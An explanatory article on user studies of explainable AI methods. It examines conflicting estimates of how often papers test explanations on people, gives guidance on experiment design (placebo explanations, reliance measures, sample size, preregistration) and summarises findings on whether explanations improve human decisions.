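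| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced an XAI method at 12 conferences | 2014–2020 | A user study | 22%, about 69 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 XAI papers at 3 machine-learning conferences | 2023–2024 | A user study, according to a language model | 11%, about 68 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | No limit | A test of an explanation method on people | 128 (0.7%) |

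The first row contradicts Suh and colleagues' claim that none of the 23 papers included empirical testing. Miller and colleagues scored five of them as evaluated with data on human behaviour. They excluded one of the 23, a psychology survey, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. Three of those 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the remaining 14 had a human evaluation, including an early version of the LIME paper. The fifth evaluated paper was among those they considered off topic.

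The mistake may come from the 2017 paper's discussion, which is more pessimistic than its table. Miller and colleagues write that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", which a reader could easily take for a count of zero. Suh and colleagues also wrongly describe the 23 papers as published at the workshop. They were related work that researchers had suggested for its website, and the oldest dated from 1991. Miller and colleagues called their survey illustrative and nowhere near comprehensive, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

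The meaning of the 5% has changed from paper to paper. Nauta and colleagues describe it as the share of papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) describes it as the share that conducted an "empirical evaluation", a term it uses for studies with people. Stefanowski, who gives the sample as 381 papers but does not name the review, writes that 5% focused explicitly on a deeper evaluation. If the first description is right, a paper could have qualified with an automated metric alone, so the 5% does not measure how common user studies are and does not belong in an argument about the 0.7%.

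Later papers have also misquoted Nauta and colleagues' result. They found that 22% of the 312 papers had a user study and that 23% of those studies used domain experts. That is about 16 of 69 studies, so around 5% of all the papers tested their method on experts. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* drops the words "of which" and reports that 23% of the research used domain experts, more than four times the correct figure. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) gives the sample as nearly 400 papers and the 23% as studies of people who are *not* experts. It is safer to quote the 22% from the original paper.

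Suh and colleagues correctly report that Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers. That leaves eight papers that did test on users, but the discussion in Wells and Bednarz lists nine. The share that tested on users may therefore be 36% instead of 32%, which makes little difference with so few papers.

For the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about it. To check its reliability, they picked 25 of its more than 12,000 answers at random, answered those questions themselves, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). On average, only about one answer in a sample that size would be about user studies, so the 88% agreement is almost no evidence of how accurate the 11% figure is.

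Errors matter more when what is being counted is uncommon. If the model found every real user study but also wrongly counted one in twenty of the papers without one, the true share would be about 6%. If it counted no papers wrongly but missed a third of the real studies, the true share would be between 16% and 17%. A person could settle this by reading the 68 or so papers the model marked as having a user study and a sample of the others.

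Even with that uncertainty, the 11% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7%. It implies that three conferences published about 68 papers with user studies in two years, more than half the number Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say researchers test on people more often.

### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between 0.7% and the other results comes from which papers the researchers included and how closely they read them. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced an explanation method, and they read the main text of each. Suh and colleagues included any paper that mentioned explainable or transparent AI, and they counted a test only if the abstract described it using particular terms. Nauta and colleagues skipped the appendices, where machine-learning researchers often put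 extra experiments, so even their 22% may be slightly low.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a test. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a 2019 review by Anjomshoae and colleagues of work on explainable robots and software agents. In that review, 32% of the studies had no evaluation, 59% had only an informal user study, and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. Depending on the standard, the same papers could show that most researchers test on people or that few do so properly. Suh and colleagues applied a loose standard, so strictness cannot explain their low figure.

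Counting papers also hides later tests of the same method. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that user studies take time and money, so researchers usually run them when a system is a late prototype. The paper that introduces a method may then contain no user study, while a later paper, perhaps by another team, does. Nauta and colleagues excluded 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing one, so their 22% does not count any user studies in those papers.

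The two largest counts outside Lincoln Laboratory differ by more than chance would explain. The 95% interval is about 18% to 27% for Nauta and colleagues and 9% to 14% for Moshkovitz and colleagues. User studies may have become rarer, although Nauta and colleagues found that the share held steady at around 20% for years. The growth of mechanistic interpretability could explain only a little of the fall. Even if none of those papers had a user study, removing them all would raise Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure only from 11% to about 14%. The remaining difference could come from the choice of conferences, the inclusion of papers that introduce no method, or the language model's mistakes.

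Roughly one in ten to one in four papers about explanation methods at leading AI conferences include a user study. The two small samples gave slightly higher rates, 29% of 14 papers and 32% of 25, but samples that small are compatible with true rates from about 12% to 55%. No comparable figure exists for the much broader collection that Suh and colleagues searched. The rate there is probably lower than at the conferences, because the collection includes many applied papers like the agronomist's, but it is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. If it matched the conference results of 11% to 22%, the collection would contain 2,000 to 4,000 tests. That is 16 to 31 times the published count, well beyond the tenfold error that Suh and colleagues thought dramatic.

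Their complaint does not depend on the exact number, however. Even in Nauta and colleagues' count, nearly four in five papers that introduced an explanation method reported no test on people, and only about one in twenty tested the method on experts in its intended field.

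## How to test an explanation on people

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a good example of such a test in fraud detection. The researchers worked with a large online merchant whose model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most payments that score below 500 and declines most that score above 617, and analysts review the rest. An analyst looks at details such as the addresses, the items bought and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague. The researchers tested whether analysts decide better when they also see an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features that had influenced the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away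 from it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues think a test of real-world usefulness needs the real task, real data, real users and an analysis that can isolate what the explanation adds. Simpler tests can still be worth running if researchers claim only what the tests can show.

### State the claim

A testable claim about an explanation specifies who will use it, what it should help them do and how to measure the result. For example, a study can test whether fraud analysts who see a model's explanations let through less fraud without taking longer. The claim that the model is "explainable" is too vague to test. Many researchers skip the step of specifying their claim, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list underspecified evaluation objectives among the field's recurring problems.

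The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends writing the goal as a decision problem. This means listing the available choices, the information people have when they choose, the unknown fact that makes a choice good or bad, and a score for each outcome. For example, an analyst reviewing a payment can approve, decline or escalate it. She has the payment details and the risk score, but does not know whether the payment is fraudulent. The score for each outcome could be the money the merchant gains or loses.

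Some claims don't need a user study. If a researcher claims that certain units inside a network detect foreign cards, she can switch those units off and see whether the model still reacts to foreign cards. The result doesn't depend on whether an analyst would understand her account. Similarly, if an explanation leads a metallurgist to suspect that an impurity weakens an alloy, he can make the alloy with and without it. Suh and colleagues exempt scientific discoveries of this kind from their call for testing on people. But if the researcher also claims that her findings will help engineers repair the model, she is making a claim about engineers and needs to test it on them.

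Before recruiting anyone, it is worth checking that the task leaves room for improvement. Hullman points out that an explanation computed from the payment details and the model's score adds no information to them, so it can only help people who don't already make full use of them. Suppose 15% of the payments are fraudulent, so approving every payment is right 85% of the time, and the best possible use of the details is right 87% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner then gains only two percentage points from the details, so this is a poor task for showing the value of an explanation.

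Hullman's second check measures how much of the available information these particular analysts already use. Researchers collect the analysts' unaided judgments and estimate how much better a perfect reasoner would do with those judgments and the payment details than with the judgments alone. If the gain is small, the analysts already use most of the information. Without these checks, researchers who find no benefit can't tell whether the explanation was bad or no explanation could have helped with the task.

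### Match the task to the claim

Different claims need different tasks. These are the four main ones, applied to the fraud tool:

| Claim | What participants do | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell how the model will behave | Predict whether it will flag a new payment | The model's output |
| People know what would change the output | Predict the effect of a different delivery address | The model's output after the change |
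| People can find faults in the model | Say whether the model is safe to use, and why | Faults the researchers planted |
| People make better decisions | Approve, decline or escalate payments | Later records of which payments were fraudulent |

The first task is forward simulation. In a typical version, every participant studies 20 past payments with the model's decisions, and half the participants also see explanations. They all then predict the model's decisions on 20 new payments without explanations. Their score is how often they predict the model's decision correctly, even when the model is wrong, so a participant who predicts that the model will miss an obvious fraud gets the point.

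Researchers sometimes leave the explanations visible while participants predict the model's output, which can give away the answer. Someone who sees six red features can guess that the model flagged the payment without understanding any of them. If the model flags one in ten of the test payments, a participant can also score 90% by always answering "not flagged". A group that sees no explanations shows how well people score by such guessing.

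Forward simulation, which asks people to predict a model's output, directly tests whether they have learned how the model behaves, so it suits a paper that claims only that. Amarasinghe and colleagues count it among the highly simplified or unrealistic tasks. This criticism is fair for fraud analysts, whose job isn't to predict the software, but predicting the car's next move is part of the job for the safety driver in the CW-Net robotaxi.

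Asking participants to predict the effect of changing an input is a stricter test of understanding. For example, they see a flagged payment and say whether the model would still flag it if the delivery address matched the card's address. The researchers then rerun the model with that change to check the predictions. The woman who misread the loan table would fail this test.

The same task would identify participants who had learned the rule about race in Rudin's example. If the researchers changed only the person's race in the input, those participants would expect a different output, but the model would give the same one.

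To test whether people can find faults, researchers can build a faulty model on purpose. They might train one version of the fraud model to treat payments made in the last minute of any hour as suspicious. Some participants should get a sound model instead. Otherwise, people who distrust everything because of the explanations would score as well as people who found the fault.

An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. It found benefits less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. So an explanation might help people predict what the fraud model will do without improving their decisions about payments.

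### Choose the participants

The claim also determines who should take part. A claim that fraud analysts will decide better has to be tested on fraud analysts. Testing on lay people can show whether a chart is legible or whether people read red and green as the designer intended, but not how the chart affects someone who has reviewed payments for ten years and already knows which details matter.

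Most researchers use lay people as participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 relied on lay users or online crowd workers. The studies had 309 participants on average, far more than most teams could recruit from a specialist profession. About half of the papers listed their participants or tasks as a limitation.

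Teams can also test in stages. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a project on conferences where senior reviewers find a suitable reviewer for each paper. A model proposes candidates, and the researchers wanted to know whether highlighting relevant passages in the candidates' documents would improve the choice. They started with a simplified task and substitute participants. This order is useful when experts are scarce because lay people can expose unclear instructions and a broken interface before any expert takes part, although the evidence for the claim still has to come from the experts.

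Researchers also have to choose whether to use a real model or simulate one. In 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a review of 73 papers, accepts such studies because they can still show which explanations people prefer. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) exclude them, arguing that real models and explanation methods have limitations that a design must take into account. Simulation is reasonable for choosing a layout, but testing a claim about LIME or SHAP requires the explanations those methods actually produce, including the confusing ones.

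### Choose the comparisons

An experiment that compares analysts who have the complete tool with analysts who have nothing cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues found this fault in an earlier study by a team that included the inventors of SHAP. In that study, five anaesthetists tried to predict low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with an AI prediction and its explanation, so any improvement could have come from the AI prediction alone.

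Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in *How can I choose an explainer?*, a fraud study that gave analysts information in three stages. Amarasinghe and colleagues built on that study and added placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model.

| What the analyst sees | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | | The analyst's unaided performance |
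| Details and risk score | Details only | What the model adds |
| Details, score and explanation | Details and score | What the explanation adds |
| Details, score and placebo | The real explanation | Whether the content matters |

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from psychology. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even if the reason conveyed nothing. An analyst may also feel surer of a decision, or rate the screen more highly, just because the screen shows reasons. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too weak a test, because almost any explanation raises satisfaction.

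There are several ways to make a placebo explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues used one that listed features picked at random and another that listed useless features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shuffled real explanations so that each appeared with the wrong case.

Each kind of placebo has a weakness. An experienced analyst may recognise the timestamp as nonsense and ignore the whole panel. Random features look more plausible, but some will be informative by chance. A shuffled explanation has the right style and length, but may mention a new delivery address when the address on the screen is five years old. An experiment that uses two kinds of placebo is more convincing than one that uses a single kind. Because a misleading placebo could cause a wrong decision, the experiment should use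 past payments, as the merchant's did.

A test that uses a placebo should still include a version without explanations. If analysts do better with the real explanation than with the placebo, the placebo may have confused them. If they do better with the real explanation than with none but no better than with the placebo, the benefit came from having something to read. The test shows that the explanation's content is useful only if analysts do better with it than with either the placebo or no explanation.

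All the explanations should look alike, as Jesus and colleagues recommend. If SHAP appears as a coloured chart and LIME as a column of numbers, the experiment compares charts with numbers as well as SHAP with LIME.

### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did. Jesus and colleagues asked their analysts to rate the statement "The explanation helped me decide faster" from 1 to 5, and also timed every decision. If the ratings and the recorded times conflict, the times are the correct measure of speed.

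Ratings of trust are harder to interpret, because more trust is not always better. An explanation that makes analysts trust a poor model does harm. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. People can also distrust a system they have to rely on. The rating doesn't show in either case whether they can tell good advice from bad.

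Ratings are still worth collecting, because analysts will stop reading an explanation they find tiresome, however well it performed in the experiment. Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with whether people's decisions were right, since an explanation that makes people more confident in wrong decisions is dangerous. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the same questions in every version of their experiment. Jesus and colleagues had asked only after analysts saw an explanation, so they couldn't compare ratings across stages.

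Researchers who use questionnaires should use existing ones unless they have a reason to write new ones. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed 73 papers, and only 19 used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. This makes it hard to compare, for example, a satisfaction score of 4.1 in one study with a 3.8 in another.

### Measure reliance as well as accuracy

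Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Measuring accuracy alone can miss a shift from one to the other.

Suppose the fraud tool recommends either approving or declining each payment, the analyst has the same two options, and the tool is right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 payments, analysts might behave like this:

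| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 800 | 720 (90%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 790 (79%) |

Because there are only two options, an analyst who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision. Explanations raise accuracy by one point, so a paper that reported only accuracy could present them as a modest success. But the analysts' job is to catch the tool's errors, and with explanations they catch half as many. Both groups are less accurate than the tool alone, which is right 80% of the time.

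The result also depends on how often the tool is right. In this example, explanations raise accuracy by 5 percentage points when the advice is right and lower it by 15 when the advice is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the tool is right more than 75% of the time. If the tool were right half the time, they would lower accuracy from 60% to 55%. Changing the mix of cases can therefore turn a benefit into a harm even if people respond to advice in the same way, which is a reason to use cases in the proportions that people will meet at work. Jesus and colleagues gave their analysts equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate of 15%.

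Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, even though some do more harm than others. In the example, the explanations lead people to reject right advice 40 fewer times but accept wrong advice 30 more times. If accepting wrong advice is more than one and a third times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the explanations do more harm than good.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It accounts for the size of each payment, the chance of losing the sale or the customer after a wrongly declined payment, and the wider damage from fraud that gets through. With made-up weights, wrongly declining a $100 payment might cost $70 and approving a $100 fraud might cost $300. If ten genuine $100 sales were worth $3,000 including the customers' future purchases, one mistake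 of each kind would give a regret of 370 ÷ 3,000, or 12.3%. The researchers counted an escalated payment as correct but added a time penalty, because a senior analyst had to review it.

Choosing a score involves judgments about what matters. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure. The officer might approve the loan anyway. The explanation would then worsen her score, but it would also let her act on a value that the score doesn't measure. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is badly specified. Experimenters can at least ask participants why they rejected the model's advice before counting every rejection as an error.

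### Let people decide first

An analyst who approves a payment after the tool recommends approval may have followed the advice or reached the same conclusion on her own. The percentages in the first table also don't distinguish between these cases. To separate them, researchers can ask for a decision before they show the advice, then let the participant revise it. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 did this.

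Suppose an analyst judges 100 payments in this way. Without advice she is right about 70 of them.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Payments | Simple measure | Decide-first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
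| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted |

(In the two remaining combinations, the person abandons a decision that the AI agreed with. This analyst never does.)

She followed 72 of the 80 pieces of right advice and rejected 6 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, the same 90% and 30% as before. But the new table shows that she needed the right advice only 20 times. She accepted it in 12 of those cases, a relative AI reliance of 60%. The wrong advice contradicted a correct decision 10 times, and she stood by her decision in 6 of those cases, a relative self-reliance of 60%. In the other 10 cases of wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake.

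If her first decisions stayed the same and explanations moved her to the 95% and 15% in the earlier example, her relative AI reliance would rise to 80% and her relative self-reliance would fall to 30%. These figures measure the explanations' effect better than the 78% and 79% because they leave out payments on which the advice could not have changed her mind.

Researchers often report how frequently people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but these rates don't measure whether the AI was right. Having participants answer before they see the AI's advice also has a drawback, because committing to an answer may change how they treat the advice. If the real tool shows its score from the start, a second experiment should do the same.

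### Work out how many people are needed

Sample size depends mostly on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose analysts make correct decisions 70% of the time with the risk score alone, and the merchant would adopt explanations that raised this to 75%. By the usual convention, the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

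7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 7.85 comes from the two conventional percentages. The term in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The last figure is the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a careful analyst tends to be right more often on everything. If each person makes 20 decisions, even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's decisions multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,440 decisions, which takes 122 people.

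Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With 100 decisions per person, the experiment would still need 75 people per group, and no number of decisions would bring that below 63. More people are needed if each person's decisions are more strongly correlated. With 20 decisions each, a correlation of 0.2 raises the requirement from 122 people per group to 300. A pilot study can show roughly how accurate people are, how much they differ, and whether they understand the instructions.

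Overreliance needs its own sample-size calculation, because only wrong advice provides evidence about it. In the earlier example, where the tool was wrong a fifth of the time, each person with 20 payments would see about four pieces of wrong advice. The experiment would need about 360 people per group to detect a fall from 30% to 25% in how often people reject wrong advice. The larger fall from 30% to 15% would show up with about 120 independent pieces of wrong advice per group, but detecting the accompanying rise in accuracy from 78% to 79% would take about 26,500 independent decisions per group. A study that measured only accuracy would almost certainly miss the explanations' effect.

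Researchers need fewer participants if each one works both with and without explanations, because each person then serves as their own comparison. But an analyst who has learned from explanations which features the model relies on will still know this when working without them.

Few XAI researchers show calculations like these. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 (82.5%) of the peer-reviewed user-study papers it examined did not justify their sample size. Readers of such papers cannot tell whether "no significant difference" means that the explanation failed or that the experiment was too small.

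### What three experts can show

Some professionals are too few or too expensive for a study to recruit 122 per group. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three fraud analysts, all of whom had taken part in the earlier study. They could not randomly assign analysts to groups, so they randomly assigned 500 payments to each of seven versions of the tool. The analysts had not seen any of these payments before. One version showed only the payment details, another showed the details and the score, three used different explanation methods, and the other two used the placebos.

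This design can show whether explanations changed the decisions of those three people on that merchant's payments. If the decisions were independent, 500 per version would be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about eight percentage points. But at the actual fraud rate, only about 75 of the 500 payments would be fraudulent, so the share of frauds caught in any version has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Even with more payments, the experiment could not show how analysts in general would respond.

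The analysts also worked with the versions in sequence, first with the details alone, then with the score, and then with each kind of explanation, so practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Mixing the versions within each session would spread practice and fatigue evenly across them, although what analysts learned from one explanation might still affect their work on the next payment.

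A few experts are more useful for finding problems. The researchers interviewed all three analysts afterwards about how they saw the explanations, how they balanced speed against correctness, and how far the experiment differed from their normal work. If one of three analysts reads a red feature as proof of fraud, the display can mislead a professional, and the designer should fix it. If none of them misreads it, that is only weak evidence that other users won't. A misreading that affects one user in five has a 51% chance of not appearing among three participants, and an 11% chance among ten.

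### How published studies measure up

The largest review of XAI user studies suggests that few meet these standards. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers and concluded that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also use participants and settings that bear little resemblance to the real ones. The reviewers call for higher standards, and they want AI researchers to give good user studies more credit and rely less on evaluation without people.

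Having no baseline at all is a more serious fault than lacking only a placebo, because a study with no baseline cannot show that the explanation made any difference. A study without a placebo can still show that people decide better with a tool than without it, though not why.

For their healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases and narrowed the results to 274 papers on healthcare applications for a final check. Of these, 84 had no user study. Among the remaining 190, they rejected 39 because the study had not evaluated the explanation, 19 because the paper left out necessary details, and 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions. After further exclusions, including 19 for a simulated AI, they kept 82. More papers may have had each fault, because the review listed each rejected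 paper under only one reason.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observe that most researchers measure understanding, trust and performance whatever the system is for. They recommend choosing measures to suit the system and its users instead. For the fraud tool this would mean measuring decision time, because the merchant judges analysts on speed as well as correctness. For a tool that explains a diagnosis to a patient, speed hardly matters, and a better measure might be whether the patient can say what would change her risk.

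### Preregister the study and report it fully

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should state the hypotheses, the main measure, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the analysis. Rong and colleagues recommend preregistering the study, running a pilot and scripting the instructions so that every participant hears the same thing.

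The plan matters because an experiment offers many chances for a false positive. Seven versions of a tool can be compared in 21 pairs. If none of the versions differed and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 66% chance that at least one pair showed a "significant" difference. Each additional measure, such as speed or confidence, adds more chances. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins argues for preregistration on the grounds that researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data get several attempts at a positive result.

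A plan can limit the number of comparisons, and statistical corrections can account for those that remain. Jesus and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. But they compared accuracy using a chi-squared test, which treats all decisions as independent. When a few people make many decisions, a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals is safer.

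The paper should give readers enough detail to repeat the study and judge whom its results apply to. It should report how the researchers recruited participants, what they paid them, what the participants knew about the task, and whether they had any connection to the researchers. It should also include the instructions, pictures of every version of the screen, how often the AI was right on the cases shown, and the results for every planned condition and measure, including disappointing ones. It should report how often participants followed right and wrong advice separately, because readers cannot work out overreliance from accuracy alone.

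Collins argues that researchers should also post their data, because most of these experiments use abstract tasks and the data are hardly sensitive. Payment records are more sensitive, so a team that works with a merchant may be able to release only the analysis code, the study materials and the analysts' decisions, without the customers' details.

The conclusion should match the sample. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* rewrites sentences that claim too much. For example, it changes one paper's conclusion that "people do not fully trust algorithms" to say that participants did not fully trust them. A team that tests explanations on three fraud analysts at one merchant can report that the explanations helped those three, but not that they help fraud analysts in general.

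## What user studies of explanations have found

Most user studies test whether explanations help people understand an AI system or make better decisions with it. Some explanations improve understanding, while others confuse their intended readers. Improving decisions is harder. In most recent experiments, adding an explanation to the AI's answer changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, and people often followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

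### Understanding the system

The Lincoln Laboratory researchers had run their own user study before they counted other people's. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested the common belief that people can check an AI system's plans by reading formal specifications. Their 62 participants, some with training in formal methods, read specifications for an agent playing capture the flag and judged whether an agent that obeyed them would stay safe and win. Their judgments were correct about 45% of the time. They accepted faulty specifications too readily, and the trained participants in particular were overconfident. The specifications were exact, so the errors came from misreading them rather than from any unfaithfulness in the specifications.

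*More Questions than Answers* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial in which contradictory explanations confused cybersecurity analysts. The team worked with a neural network that decides whether Python files contain machine learning, which helps analysts find code that needs extra testing. They used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that counted for or against each decision, hoping that two methods would be more robust than one. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the network's answer while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. The two methods calculate a word's contribution differently, so they can disagree without either being faulty, but the analysts had no reason to know that. Some analysts also expected the highlighting to retrain the network and correct its mistakes.

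The highlighting had some value, since it led one user to ask whether the network should be relying on "def" and "print", which are common in Python programs of every kind. Suh and colleagues gathered these impressions during demonstrations and had not yet run a formal evaluation, so they could identify ways that explanations can confuse people but not measure how often this happens.

Putting SHAP's numbers into sentences may help people understand a model's reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP's output into a short story about the decision. People who read the story tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw output, but they were no more likely to agree with the model's decision.

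The 2026 study of CW-Net, the module that explains a self-driving car's plans, had a more encouraging result. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved online participants' predictions of what the car would do, and the test on the track also suggested an improvement. CW-Net has several advantages over the cybersecurity tool. It uses a vocabulary that any driver knows, the planner has to use the same concepts that the driver sees, and a safety driver's job includes predicting what the car will do.

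Scores for correct predictions can understate the value of an explanation. A driver may correctly predict that a car will stop while wrongly believing that it has seen a cyclist. An explanation that corrects this belief gives the driver a reason to slow down or take over earlier next time, even if the prediction stays the same. But the driver has to read it in time, and The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. CW-Net also sometimes names the wrong concept, and its developers call it a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner.

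Understanding a model better does not always help people use it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice its large errors. Participants seem to have concentrated on the model's reasoning and neglected the case they were judging.

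### Early trials with professionals

The two fraud-detection experiments with LIME and SHAP were among the first to test real analysts' decisions. In the 2021 experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the payment details. Adding the model's risk score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations as well recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the analysts still made more mistakes than they did without AI.

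Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or a third method added anything. They concluded that seemingly minor choices in the first experiment had produced a misleading result. The second experiment had only three analysts, so it is weak evidence in general, but it undermines the earlier finding in favour of explanations.

Professionals may also ignore explanations. For *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2022 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added SHAP explanations to the software that 11 working security analysts used to investigate suspicious files. The team recorded the analysts' clicks and decisions in the background before and after the change. The analysts rarely used the explanations, and their decisions became no more accurate.

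One likely reason is that the analysts made their decisions in a central dashboard that showed the model's verdict but not the explanation. They were under time pressure and had to open another program to see why the model had flagged a file. The trial was therefore more a test of whether analysts would seek out an explanation than of whether reading one would help them. Nyre-Yu and colleagues considered the tool a failure for this task, though another group of cybersecurity staff showed interest in it.

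### Separating the answer from the explanation

Recent experiments mostly use explanations written by large language models, which can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much people gained from the AI's answer separately from how much they gained from its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose the missing panel on their own, saw the AI's choice, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the model. They could change their answer at each step.

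| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The whole improvement came from the AI's answer. After the explanation, the students' confidence in their answers rose by a statistically significant amount, but their accuracy did not improve. It fell by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

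Cohen and colleagues also analysed 206 cases in which a student had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The students had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which may have made them too willing to accept its answers. The language model behind the written explanations had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles, or 62.5%.

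A second experiment compared five groups of 20 students, each solving ten puzzles. In the four groups with AI help, the AI was right on six of the ten.

| What the group saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% |
| AI's answer | 53.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% |
| Answer and written explanation | 57.0% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 60.5% |

With 200 decisions per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 10 percentage points, so the differences among the four groups with AI help could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had harder ones.

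The biggest change in the revised paper is in how often people corrected the AI when it was wrong. Students with written explanations did so 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the groups' correction rates and concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. In the revised version, the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.055, where the usual cut-off is 0.05).

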